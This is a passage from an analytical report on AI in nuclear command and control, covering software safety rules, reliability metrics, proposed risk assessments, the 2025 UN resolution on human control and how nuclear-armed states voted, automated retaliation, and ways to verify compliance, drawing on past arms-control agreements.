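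A companion manual, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), requires every critical signal, such as the command to arm or launch, to originate in a deliberate human action. It also requires that software not be able to change its own instructions. The manual's definition of software includes parameters and data files that affect how a weapon system operates, so this rule would probably exclude a model that kept learning while in service. The manual applies to software that helps to target, arm, authorize, launch or monitor a weapon, but it does not list early warning. The Air Force has since begun to revise the manual, partly to keep up with emerging technology, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*.

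US Strategic Command also measures the reliability of command procedures. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted instruction from June 2020. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to carry it out in time, measured from when the command center transmits the message to when the weapon leaves. It rates a radio link between an airborne command post and missile silos as fully satisfactory if it works 99 percent of the time and unacceptable if it works less than 96 percent of the time. The results for the crews are secret.

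Strategic Command does not include the chance that a crew will receive and act on an order when it calculates whether a weapon will reach its target. Hayes shows why this matters with an invented example. If a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew has an 85 percent chance of receiving and acting on an order, the combined probability is 76.5 percent.

The instruction shows that the military is willing to assess human procedures numerically, which helps Saltini and Pan's case. But it measures whether crews carry out valid orders, so a crew could score perfectly while carrying out an order that should never have been given. It has no measures for AI, such as false-alarm rates or resistance to deliberate deception, though Strategic Command may have updated it since 2020.

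Hayes also revives a 1987 objection by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defense secretary. Carter argued that analysts can estimate a missile's reliability from repeated tests, but not the reliability of a command network during a nuclear war. Satellites, aircraft and power supplies would fail and recover from minute to minute, and any single figure would rest on too many assumptions to mean much. Hayes fears that precise-looking figures could make a president too confident that a nuclear war would go as planned. An official figure for the risk of accidental launch could similarly lead people to trust an AI system too much.

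### Risk assessments and fail-safe reviews

Two other proposals would have governments look for dangerous faults without first agreeing on a maximum probability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends a standard assessment for any AI that the United States wants to add to nuclear command or to the maintenance of its warheads. It would have three parts:

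- Testers would measure how often a model invents information, using data that resembles what it would process in service. Much of that data would be classified.
- Operators would use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, so that testers could see whether they still caught its errors.
- Friendly attackers would try to deceive or disable the system, and testers would watch how both the software and its operators responded.

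The second test is especially valuable because it would measure how often people miss a machine's mistakes under realistic conditions, the figure most needed for an event tree. The federation also wants stricter oversight for early warning and decision support than for software that models how warheads age.

Five organizations would write the assessment, including Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency and the agency responsible for the warheads. The Pentagon's chief AI office would then carry it out with Strategic Command. That would give the assessors practical knowledge, but Strategic Command would be judging systems it wants to use. The federation also proposes seats for the AI office and the research agency on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior officials that approves requirements for American nuclear weapons. The proposal does not say what result would disqualify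 a system, so officials could complete every test and still approve a poor system.

A fail-safe review is broader because it covers a state's nuclear systems as a whole. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. The United States completed one in 1992, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The initiative, a Washington research and advocacy group, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that consider AI.

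Its main argument is that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before it is used. Reviewers would also have to examine AI in intelligence analysis and conventional targeting, as well as in nuclear command.

Reviewers could, for example, trace all software that handles both satellite and radar data and find out how often the assessments based on each have been wrong at the same time. Evaluating only a new tool might miss an older program that already connected the two. Independent reviewers are an advantage over the self-assessment checklist described earlier, but a review every few years could not keep up with models that suppliers update every few months. A state could therefore require a smaller review before each major update.

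### Is there a duty to use AI?

All of these safeguards are based on the assumption that AI must be proven reliable before anyone depends on it. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, places part of the burden of proof on those who would not use AI. He argues that nuclear strategy consists largely of anticipating how an adversary will react, and that if AI can do this better than people, "it's irresponsible not to use" it.

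In Peters's example, the United States is at war and considers destroying a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model of Chinese leaders, their aims and their forces might predict a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance that China does nothing, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Peters invented these figures. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input, and people would still make the decision.

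Leaders have a duty to use AI where it is better than the alternatives. If they ignored a better forecast and stumbled into a nuclear war, they would bear some of the blame. Likewise, if a tested AI warning tool reduced both false alarms and missed attacks, keeping an inferior system would put people at risk. But it is very hard to show that AI is better for decisions about nuclear use, because only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, twice in August 1945, against an enemy that had none.

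By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the chance of a nuclear response was no higher than the 12 percent in Peters's example would take about 25 comparable attacks without one. Ukraine has struck bomber bases in Russia and India has struck air bases in Pakistan without triggering nuclear use, but these cases are only partly similar to a war between China and the United States.

Researchers could test such models in other ways, each with a limitation:

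- **Frequent, smaller events.** A model could forecast how China will respond to naval patrols, sanctions or arms sales, and researchers could compare its Brier scores with those of human experts. This is the best test available, because the answers arrive within weeks and neither side knows them in advance. But a government that behaves predictably over arms sales may not do so when its survival is at stake.
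- **Past crises.** Language models have read how the Cuban missile crisis ended, so a correct "forecast" of it proves little. Researchers would need cases from archives that the developers had not used in training, and few of those would involve a nuclear threat.
- **War games.** A model could predict the moves of experts who play Chinese leaders. That would measure how well it imitates American or other experts, who might be wrong about China themselves.

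Human advisers have never passed such a test either, as Peters could reply, and that is a good reason to score their forecasts too. But it does not show that the model is better, and the model has the disadvantage of giving an exact percentage that looks like a measurement, which human advisers mostly don't do. Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their recommendations when asked the same question again, so planners should at least run a forecast many times and see how much the percentages vary.

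A model that had outperformed experts on hundreds of smaller events would be worth using in planning for such events. In a nuclear crisis, it could still help by suggesting a Chinese reaction that planners had overlooked, because they could judge whether the suggestion made sense. But an estimated risk of nuclear retaliation of 10 percent for one strike and 20 percent for another would give them much less reason to choose the first.

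## Why have states not agreed on a common rule?

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly noted that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state, including those four, voted for the resolution.

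### What the Assembly asked for

Mexico introduced the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. The other original sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the General Assembly's record of the draft. All six sponsors belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW).

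The first three paragraphs concern disarmament. Members reaffirm that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that no one uses them, recall a 1978 call for proposals to prevent nuclear war, and describe risk reduction as urgent but no substitute for disarmament. In the fourth, they note the spread of military AI.

In the next two paragraphs, the Assembly warns that AI could distort the information behind a decision and leave less time to respond. It adds that malfunctions, intrusions, biases and invented outputs could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly cites the Biden–Xi statement of 2024 and the French and British policy on human control in the seventh and eighth paragraphs. The ninth mentions benefits of AI, but mainly for disarmament, such as better verification.

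In the four action paragraphs, the Assembly:

1. "Demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.
2. Urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice, and that rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to report voluntarily on these measures, as far as national security allows.
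3. Stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings would develop.
4. Puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

The first of these paragraphs is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers whole systems as well as the final decision. The second may apply only to the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines as "nuclear-weapon States", so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that the Assembly did not ask them to publish anything.

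The resolution is not binding, even though it uses the word "demands". Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only make recommendations on disarmament. The Security Council can impose obligations, but the five NPT nuclear-weapon states are its permanent members and can each veto a resolution.

Assembly resolutions can also be evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered a series of resolutions declaring the use of these weapons illegal. The court found that the resolutions did not establish that states believed the law prohibited such use, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness, and every state that would have to change its conduct withheld support.

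### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
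| China | Abstained | Similar to the other NPT nuclear-weapon states' reasons, according to RSIS |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI |
| India | Abstained | States lack a common understanding of key concepts, and AI might improve nuclear command |
| Israel | Against | No explanation found |
| North Korea | Against | No explanation found |
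| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omitted nuclear risks of AI outside command systems and overlooked differences in national practice, according to RSIS |
| Russia | Against | The resolution was premature, and nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject first |

France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States after the committee vote on October 31. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments opposed the resolution but repeated their promise of human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision.

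Their objection has some basis in the text, since the Assembly did not mention that AI might improve early warning. But that omission alone does not explain a vote against the resolution. Australia also wanted more about the opportunities, yet it voted in favor, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It thought the resolution would show that countries expect human control. Japan had a similar concern about balance and abstained, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

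A more likely explanation is that nuclear-armed states did not want others to set expectations for them. RSIS suggests that even a nonbinding resolution can create such expectations. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian research institute, argues that the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain their strategy. Both are inferences from the votes, but they fit the fact that these governments accept human control in their own statements and reject it when another country demands it.

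Mexico had tried to accommodate the nuclear-weapon states by holding consultations from July 2025 and proposing no new institution, process or budget. Egypt voted in favor but complained that the sponsors had given up much of the original text's ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it. Switzerland, which also voted in favor, preferred the narrower text. The concessions may have won over some countries without nuclear weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons voted in favor.

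India's vote shows that a state can abstain without disagreeing with the principle of human control. Its delegate told the committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that states should not stigmatize a whole technology. In February 2026, India made a formal statement on human control to the Conference on Disarmament. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that this statement shares the same basic conviction as the resolution India had declined to support.

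### The conferences of 2026

The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was the next opportunity for a common text. Russia and the United States each submitted a report that promised human control, but the conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). Review conferences work by consensus, so a few governments can keep a subject out of the final document. Even an agreed text would not have covered every nuclear-armed state, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

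Countries that reject nuclear weapons did agree on a text. The first conference to review the TPNW ended in New York on December 4, 2026. The 75 parties warned about AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early warning, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. An Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), counts a further 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty, and 46 observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

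The TPNW parties named early warning, which the General Assembly had not done in 2025. Their declaration also shows that governments opposed to all nuclear weapons can still support an interim rule on how other states control them.

Resolution 80/23 placed the subject on the provisional agenda for the General Assembly's 2026 session. It is unclear whether members have voted on a follow-up text.

### Terms without agreed meanings

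Russia told the First Committee that countries had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so any commitment would be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations. In separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that it has no legal basis and politicizes the discussion. Russia wants each state to decide how it will control its own weapons.

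The lack of a definition of AI matters less than Russia suggested. The Assembly demanded human control of all nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI, so a state could not avoid that demand by calling its warning software ordinary automation. The definition matters more for the request to publish policies, which covers only systems that integrate AI. If rule-based programs count as AI, even the missile-warning satellites of the 1970s used it.

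The objection is much stronger for "human control", which governments can take to mean anything from an officer checking every alert to a president making the final decision. Switzerland voted in favor but raised the related concern that the text did not consider what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

Governments that agreed to make their systems "traceable" and "explainable" could still disagree about whether a particular tool was allowed, because they might interpret those terms differently. One government might call a warning tool traceable because it stores a log, while another might require enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct each alarm. A confidence score might count as an explanation in one country but not in another.

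States have made agreements with undefined terms before. The NPT, for example, does not define a nuclear weapon, but its members broadly agree on what one is. They have no such agreement on how much a person must do to control a warning system.

Russia also uses vague language when it suits its purposes. A few months after the vote, it promised "decisive human involvement" in nuclear matters without defining the phrase. Russia can interpret its own promise as it likes, but other governments would have a say in what a common rule meant. The dispute over definitions is therefore partly about who decides whether a state has complied.

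### Where nuclear command ends

Even with a precise definition of human control, states would still have to decide which systems it covers. Suppose a commercial satellite company uses AI to find mobile missile launchers in its images. It sells the results to a defense ministry, whose analysts use them to follow an adversary's conventional forces. During a crisis, the software mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for nuclear missile launchers leaving their base. The analysts report the sighting, and advisers tell the president that the adversary may be preparing a nuclear attack.

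The Assembly's text applies to "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" but does not mention conventional sensors or commercial satellites, so it can be read narrowly or broadly. A narrow reading would leave out the satellite, the company's software and the ministry's intelligence tools, because none of them belongs to the nuclear command system. A broader reading would cover the intelligence tools once their results regularly reached nuclear commanders.

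Governments have good reasons to resist a rule that covers every system that might influence a nuclear decision. Almost any military sensor might, so the rule would regulate much of an armed force's intelligence work. It could also cover satellite companies, which may be based in another country and have hundreds of civilian customers. A defense ministry can control how it uses a company's results, but it may have no power over how the company trains its software.

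A rule limited to nuclear command would miss the most likely route for AI errors, since armed forces are adopting AI faster in conventional operations. Several governments wanted the UN to consider more than nuclear command. Besides Pakistan's objection about risks outside nuclear command, Egypt wanted attention to AI throughout the life cycle of nuclear weapons. Russia said that discussing the nuclear uses of AI separately from the wider strategic balance would be counterproductive. These positions would be hard to combine into one rule, because Egypt was seeking stronger limits on nuclear weapons while Russia opposed the resolution.

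States could apply the rule where information enters nuclear command instead of regulating every sensor. A person would have to examine any AI-produced assessment before it reached the officers who judge nuclear warnings. In the example, that person would need the original satellite images, because the company's label alone would not reveal the fuel trucks.

### Why a state might want automation

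Nuclear-armed states also disagree about a rule because AI could help some of them more than others. The expected benefits, according to ORF, are more accurate information processing, better early warning and fewer false alarms. In Alice Saltini's comparison of official and expert writing in China, Russia and the United States, which ORF reproduces, writers in all three countries saw uses for AI in early warning, command and targeting. Russian sources also mentioned planning for retaliation, while some Chinese experts warned against relying on AI too much.

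The strongest incentive to automate the launch itself comes from fear of a first strike. Deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that an attack would bring retaliation. If the enemy thinks it can kill the leaders, cut their communications or destroy their missiles before they respond, it has less reason to hold back. A state in this position has several options:

- It can build submarines or mobile missiles that would survive an attack, but these are expensive and take years to develop.
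- It can launch as soon as sensors report an attack, which leaves little time to discover a false alarm.
- It can authorize officers to retaliate if the leaders are dead, but it must then trust those officers not to act too soon.
- It can have a machine order retaliation, which would not depend on an officer's survival or willingness to act, but might respond to an attack that had not happened.

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, combined elements of the last two. Some Americans also support automated retaliation. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier weapons might leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack and direct a response its leaders had chosen in advance. The US government has not adopted the proposal.

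Automatic retaliation might appeal to a government that fears an attack on its command system. Suppose its leaders believe there is a 1 percent chance each year that a rival will try to destroy that system, and that automatic retaliation would reduce this to 0.2 percent. If they consider a mistaken launch as bad as an attack, they would gain from automatic retaliation as long as the chance of it causing a mistaken launch was below 0.8 percent a year.

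If a crisis raised the chance of attack to 20 percent and automation could reduce it to 4 percent, the same leaders might accept a much less reliable machine. They would have to estimate these figures from very little evidence, so fear could easily lead them to exaggerate the benefit. A promise not to automate is therefore hardest to keep when the danger seems greatest.

Other countries would gain little from the machine's protection of those leaders, but a mistaken launch could kill their own people. This gives them a strong reason to want a common rule, and it helps explain why countries without nuclear weapons are more eager for one.

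In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also expected states to be more willing to use risky forms of automation when they feared losing their ability to retaliate. North Korea appears to be an example, since it has a small arsenal and a law on automatic retaliation.

Fear of a first strike cannot explain all the votes. France, the United Kingdom and the United States keep missile submarines at sea that could retaliate after an attack, so they have relatively little need for an automatic launch. They may still want to use AI in warning and planning, or to remain free to use technology that does not yet exist. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, but argues that a rigid doctrine would be too risky for India while its rivals adopt AI. Even a government with no plan to automate may therefore hesitate to give up the option.

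These governments might all be safer if none of them automated a launch. But software is easy to hide, so each would have to trust that its rivals had also given up the option.

### Experiments on automated threats

In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz studied another possible motive for automation, which is to make nuclear threats more convincing. An opponent may think a leader who threatens nuclear war is bluffing, because carrying out the threat could get the leader's own country destroyed. If a machine would launch automatically once the opponent crossed a line, the leader could no longer back down at the last moment, and the opponent might take the threat more seriously.

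The researchers tested this with survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. They registered their predictions before collecting the data. Participants considered a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member that the United Kingdom has promised to help defend. The researchers compared reactions to nuclear threats made with and without an automated launch system. Automation could make the threats more credible and people more willing to back down.

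The study is more useful than a survey of the public alone because it sampled members of Parliament, who may influence real decisions about war. Schwartz and Horowitz consider automated threats extremely dangerous and do not recommend them. They present the results as a warning that an aggressive state might find automation useful.

Such threats might not work in practice. The participants reacted to a description, while a real government would have to decide whether the automated system existed and whether its owner had kept a secret way to switch it off. A government that doubted the claim might find the threat no more convincing than an ordinary one, and one that believed it might try to disable the system or strike first instead of backing down. The experiments also concern one crisis and one country, so Chinese, Indian or American leaders might react differently.

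An automated threat also works only if the opponent understands exactly what would trigger it. In a real conflict, a border skirmish or a faulty sensor might set off the machine even if the opponent was trying to comply. If both sides made automated threats, neither leader could stop the war by conceding after a mistake.

The study identifies an advantage that a government might secretly want to preserve. It does not explain the 2025 vote, because no nuclear-armed state has publicly given coercion as a reason to oppose a rule on human control.

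### The split over disarmament

Many supporters of resolution 80/23 accepted human control only as a temporary measure. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears in three of the four action paragraphs. Mexico told the First Committee that elimination was the only guarantee against the risks. Zimbabwe stressed that its vote for human control did not license any use or threat of use. These governments did not want to suggest that a nuclear attack would be acceptable if a person ordered it.

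Nuclear-armed states see disarmament as dependent on their security. In their joint statement, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they wanted a world without nuclear weapons, but through verifiable steps that preserve stability. They rejected the TPNW as ineffective and complained of an opaque nuclear buildup by one country, apparently China. Pakistan, explaining its votes on other resolutions, said a purely humanitarian approach ignores the legitimate concerns of states that rely on nuclear weapons to deter attack.

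Disarmament language may have made it harder for these governments to support resolution 80/23, but they did not give it as their reason for opposing the resolution. The resolution does not mention the TPNW, and France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States had already accepted a reference to "a world free of nuclear weapons" in the 2024 Seoul Blueprint on military AI. The Blueprint's wording was milder, however, because it preserved disarmament as an ultimate goal, while the Assembly called elimination the "only" absolute guarantee against nuclear use.

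A text that does not mention disarmament might attract more nuclear-armed states but lose some of the 118 supporters. The Seoul wording shows that a compromise is possible, at least in a voluntary document.

### American opposition to global AI governance

The United States also objects to UN rules on military AI in general. At the same Assembly meeting in December 2025, it voted against a broader resolution on the subject, which passed 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed that resolution nor abstained, so their objection to resolution 80/23 seems to have been narrower than the American one.

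The US delegation warned that the broader resolution could lead to centralized control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters". It also called any UN attempt to decide how AI develops "a gross violation of national sovereignty" that would hold back innovation, as quoted in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) links this position to President Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in AI.

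These fears go well beyond what the broader resolution does. The Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, which Bjertén and Varella say would last three days. It did not create a regulator or give anyone power over American forces. The US argument is more persuasive as a concern about what might follow, because voluntary discussions can create political expectations and eventually lead to a treaty. A government that publishes its policies and answers to a free press might find such expectations harder to ignore than a secretive rival would.

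Supporters of UN talks can answer that national sovereignty does not protect other countries from a mistaken nuclear launch. Most governments play no part in designing nuclear command systems, and the General Assembly is one of the few places where they can question the governments that do.

Russia's position differs from the American one. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations. The draft left out military uses.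 Russia therefore accepts a UN role in civilian AI but wants nuclear-armed states to take the lead on AI in nuclear command.

Talks among the nuclear-armed states could be more practical, because those states know their own systems and could change them. Australia made a related point when it urged Mexico to keep engaging them. But the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on a common rule among themselves either, and a private negotiation would leave out most of the countries that an accidental nuclear war would harm.

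## How could a rule be verified and enforced?

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, covered objects that inspectors could count. Each country could deploy up to 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and up to 1,550 warheads. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their forces, and each could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and the hosts opened its nose to show the warheads, which were covered so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Between visits, each country monitored the other's bases by satellite. Even so, the inspections depended on political goodwill. They stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

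AI software is much harder to inspect than missiles or silos. A trained model is a file that may fit on a portable drive, so counting copies is pointless. An engineer could replace the inspected version within minutes of the inspectors leaving, whereas a new missile silo takes months to build. Even with full access to a model, inspectors might learn little, because specialists cannot reliably predict from its weights how it will behave in a rare situation. Nuclear command computers are also among a state's most closely guarded equipment.

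In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher on technology and security, concludes that any international limit on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellite images cannot show AI development inside buildings. On-site inspectors could learn what a computer does only by viewing the code running on it, and a determined state could disguise that code's purpose. Judged against the high-confidence checks of past arms control, as Lin does, he is probably right about limits on software. But some proposed rules concern the equipment and people around the software, which leave more evidence.

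### Four rules put to the test

| Rule | Possible evidence of compliance | Who could see it | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI may authorize a launch | Launch controls that need two people; wiring with no path from software to the launch circuit | Domestic inspectors; foreign visitors at one chosen site, at most | Build a second path elsewhere, or connect one in a crisis |
| No AI may be the only source of an attack warning | Separate sensors and displays; records of past alarms; drills with the AI switched off | Domestic inspectors; rivals can see that the radars exist but not how officers use them | Run both sensors through one model, or let officers confirm alarms without checking |
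| A minimum time for human deliberation | Time-stamped records of conferences and drills; forces that do not depend on rapid launch | Domestic inspectors see the records; rivals see part of the force posture | Start the clock early, or ignore the rule in a crisis |
| An annual safety review | The reviewers' names, the scope, the findings and a list of repairs | Cleared legislators see the report; rivals and the public see a summary | Choose friendly reviewers or leave out the riskiest system |

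**Launch authority.** A state could demonstrate part of its compliance with the first rule. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes that AI used for early warning stay physically disconnected from launch authority. A state could show visitors that no cable connects the two more easily than it could show that a program is harmless, though the visitors could not rule out a connection somewhere else.

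The wording of the rule also matters. Inspectors in the bunker of Perimeter, Russia's retaliation system, would find officers at the controls and might conclude that Russia was obeying the rule, even though a machine would decide when they could launch. A better rule would also forbid software from transferring launch authority.

A rival can use its own satellites to confirm that a state has radars to warn of an attack, but it cannot see whether one program interprets both the radar and satellite data, which would remove much of the value of a second sensor. The state could show visitors how its officers handled a missile test both countries already knew about, with the satellite and radar reports on separate screens. That would reveal less than showing them a real alarm, but the visitors would see only what the hosts had prepared.

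**Time to deliberate.** *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a similar rule for conventional weapons. Congress would require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but commanders could waive the rule and some urgent defensive uses would be exempt.

For nuclear weapons, choosing the minimum time could amount to choosing a strategy. A ten-minute minimum would effectively rule out launching land-based missiles before incoming warheads arrive, while a two-minute minimum would change little. An exemption for attacks with very short warning would remove the protection where a hurried mistake is most likely.

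A record that a leader had ignored the minimum wait before launch would come too late to stop the missiles. Better evidence is available in peacetime. A state has less reason to break the rule if it has trained its crews to wait and has enough submarines to retaliate later. Rivals can observe some of this evidence, such as whether bombers are on alert, but they cannot see how quickly a silo crew could act.

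The fourth rule, annual review, is the easiest to check because the evidence is a document. The United States already reviews its nuclear warheads annually. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command assess whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and the president and Congress receive the results. A state could review AI in nuclear command in a similar way, using the risk assessment that the Federation of American Scientists proposes. Outsiders could confirm that a review took place, but they would have to trust the reviewers about its quality.

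### Which methods have governments tried?

States already make declarations about human control, and outsiders can compare these with other public evidence. For example, Kimball reports that in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. A foreign analyst could ask which uses the admiral meant and whether the American promise to keep a human in the loop covers them.

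Governments and researchers have also tried expert exchanges. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and Lin mentions informal talks among specialists from the nuclear powers. These meetings can clarify what each side means by a term such as "human control", but they cannot establish whether a government is telling the truth, and the participants themselves may not know.

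The best precedent for a demonstration of procedure came at the end of 1999, when officials feared that computers would misread the year 2000 and disrupt missile warning. For several weeks Russian officers sat beside Americans at an Air Force base in Colorado, where they watched information from the American warning system and had a telephone line to Moscow. The arrangement let both sides quickly discuss a suspicious signal, but it did not let either inspect the other's software. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent center in Moscow, but they never did.

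Conventional forces have a longer history of observed exercises. In 1986, European states, the Soviet Union, Canada and the United States agreed to invite observers to large military exercises. In a nuclear version, which exists only as an idea, observers could watch officers reject a false AI warning during a drill. But they would learn little from a well-rehearsed drill about how an ordinary crew behaves on a night shift.

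States collect intelligence on one another's command systems whether or not they have an agreement. Satellites can photograph radars and antennas, and spies, intercepted messages or defectors might reveal how a warning program works, but these methods may fail. Perimeter entered service in 1985, but the public in the West learned about it only in 1993, when Bruce Blair described it after talking to Russian specialists.

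Technical attestation would let an inspector check which software a computer is running without reading the code. It could work in four steps:

1. The state and the inspector record the hash, or digital fingerprint, of an approved version.
2. A tamper-resistant chip in the computer calculates the hash of the software each time the machine starts.
3. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns that number and the hash, signed with a secret key.
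4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the two hashes. The random number prevents the state from reusing an old answer.

Cloud computing companies already use attestation, in which a chip records the software a computer starts with so that it can be checked against an approved version. No state is known to have offered this to a rival for nuclear command. A match would show that one computer had started with the approved version, but not that the version was safe, that the sensor data were genuine, or that no other computer was advising officers. Each side would also suspect the other of tampering with the chip. Attestation is more realistic inside a state, where an auditor could use it to find out whether a warning center had installed an untested update.

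### Lessons from 1971, 1988 and 1994

The Soviet Union and the United States signed an agreement on nuclear accidents on September 30, 1971. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons "as it deems necessary". They also promised to notify each other immediately of certain events that could create a risk of nuclear war, including unidentified objects on missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. Each had to announce in advance any missile test that would go beyond its territory toward the other.

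The agreement did not provide for inspections, and each government decided for itself what was serious enough to report. After the NORAD false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger, but only five days later, when the alarm was already public. The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about the 1983 alarm that Petrov judged false. The agreement gave the two countries a recognized duty to warn each other and a channel for doing so, but it did not make them open about false alarms, the kind of error that an AI warning tool might make.

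The 1988 agreement was narrower and worked better. The two governments promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. They sent the notices through special centers they had just opened in Washington and Moscow. Each country could compare the notices with what its own warning satellites detected, so it would probably notice an unannounced test. The notices became routine, and when Russia suspended New START, it said it would continue them.

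A launch notice still has to reach the radar crew. In January 1995, Norway launched a large scientific rocket after informing Russia, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crew. The crew reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway was not a party to the 1988 agreement, but the same failure could occur under any notification system.

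The detargeting pledge of January 1994 is the closest precedent for a promise about software. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that by May 30 they would no longer aim strategic missiles at each other's countries. The United States set its land-based missiles to fly to the open ocean. Neither side could check the other's computers, and crews could restore the wartime targets within minutes.

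The change offered some protection against an accidental American launch, but none if a president ordered an attack after a false warning. Blair and two colleagues wrote in 1997 that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically return to its wartime target. If so, the Russian change offered even less protection. Governments have nevertheless kept using the pledge in diplomacy, and the five NPT nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

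The best model for a rule on AI would be the 1988 agreement, which required a specific action, on a known occasion, that the other side could observe. A general promise of human control is closer to the 1994 pledge. The 1971 agreement's requirement to report false alarms is also useful, and governments could now make it more precise by listing the kinds they must report and setting a deadline.

### What Congress could enforce

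In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill that would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapon that was not under meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for one. Congress did not pass it, and the weaker policy in section 1638 followed in 2024.

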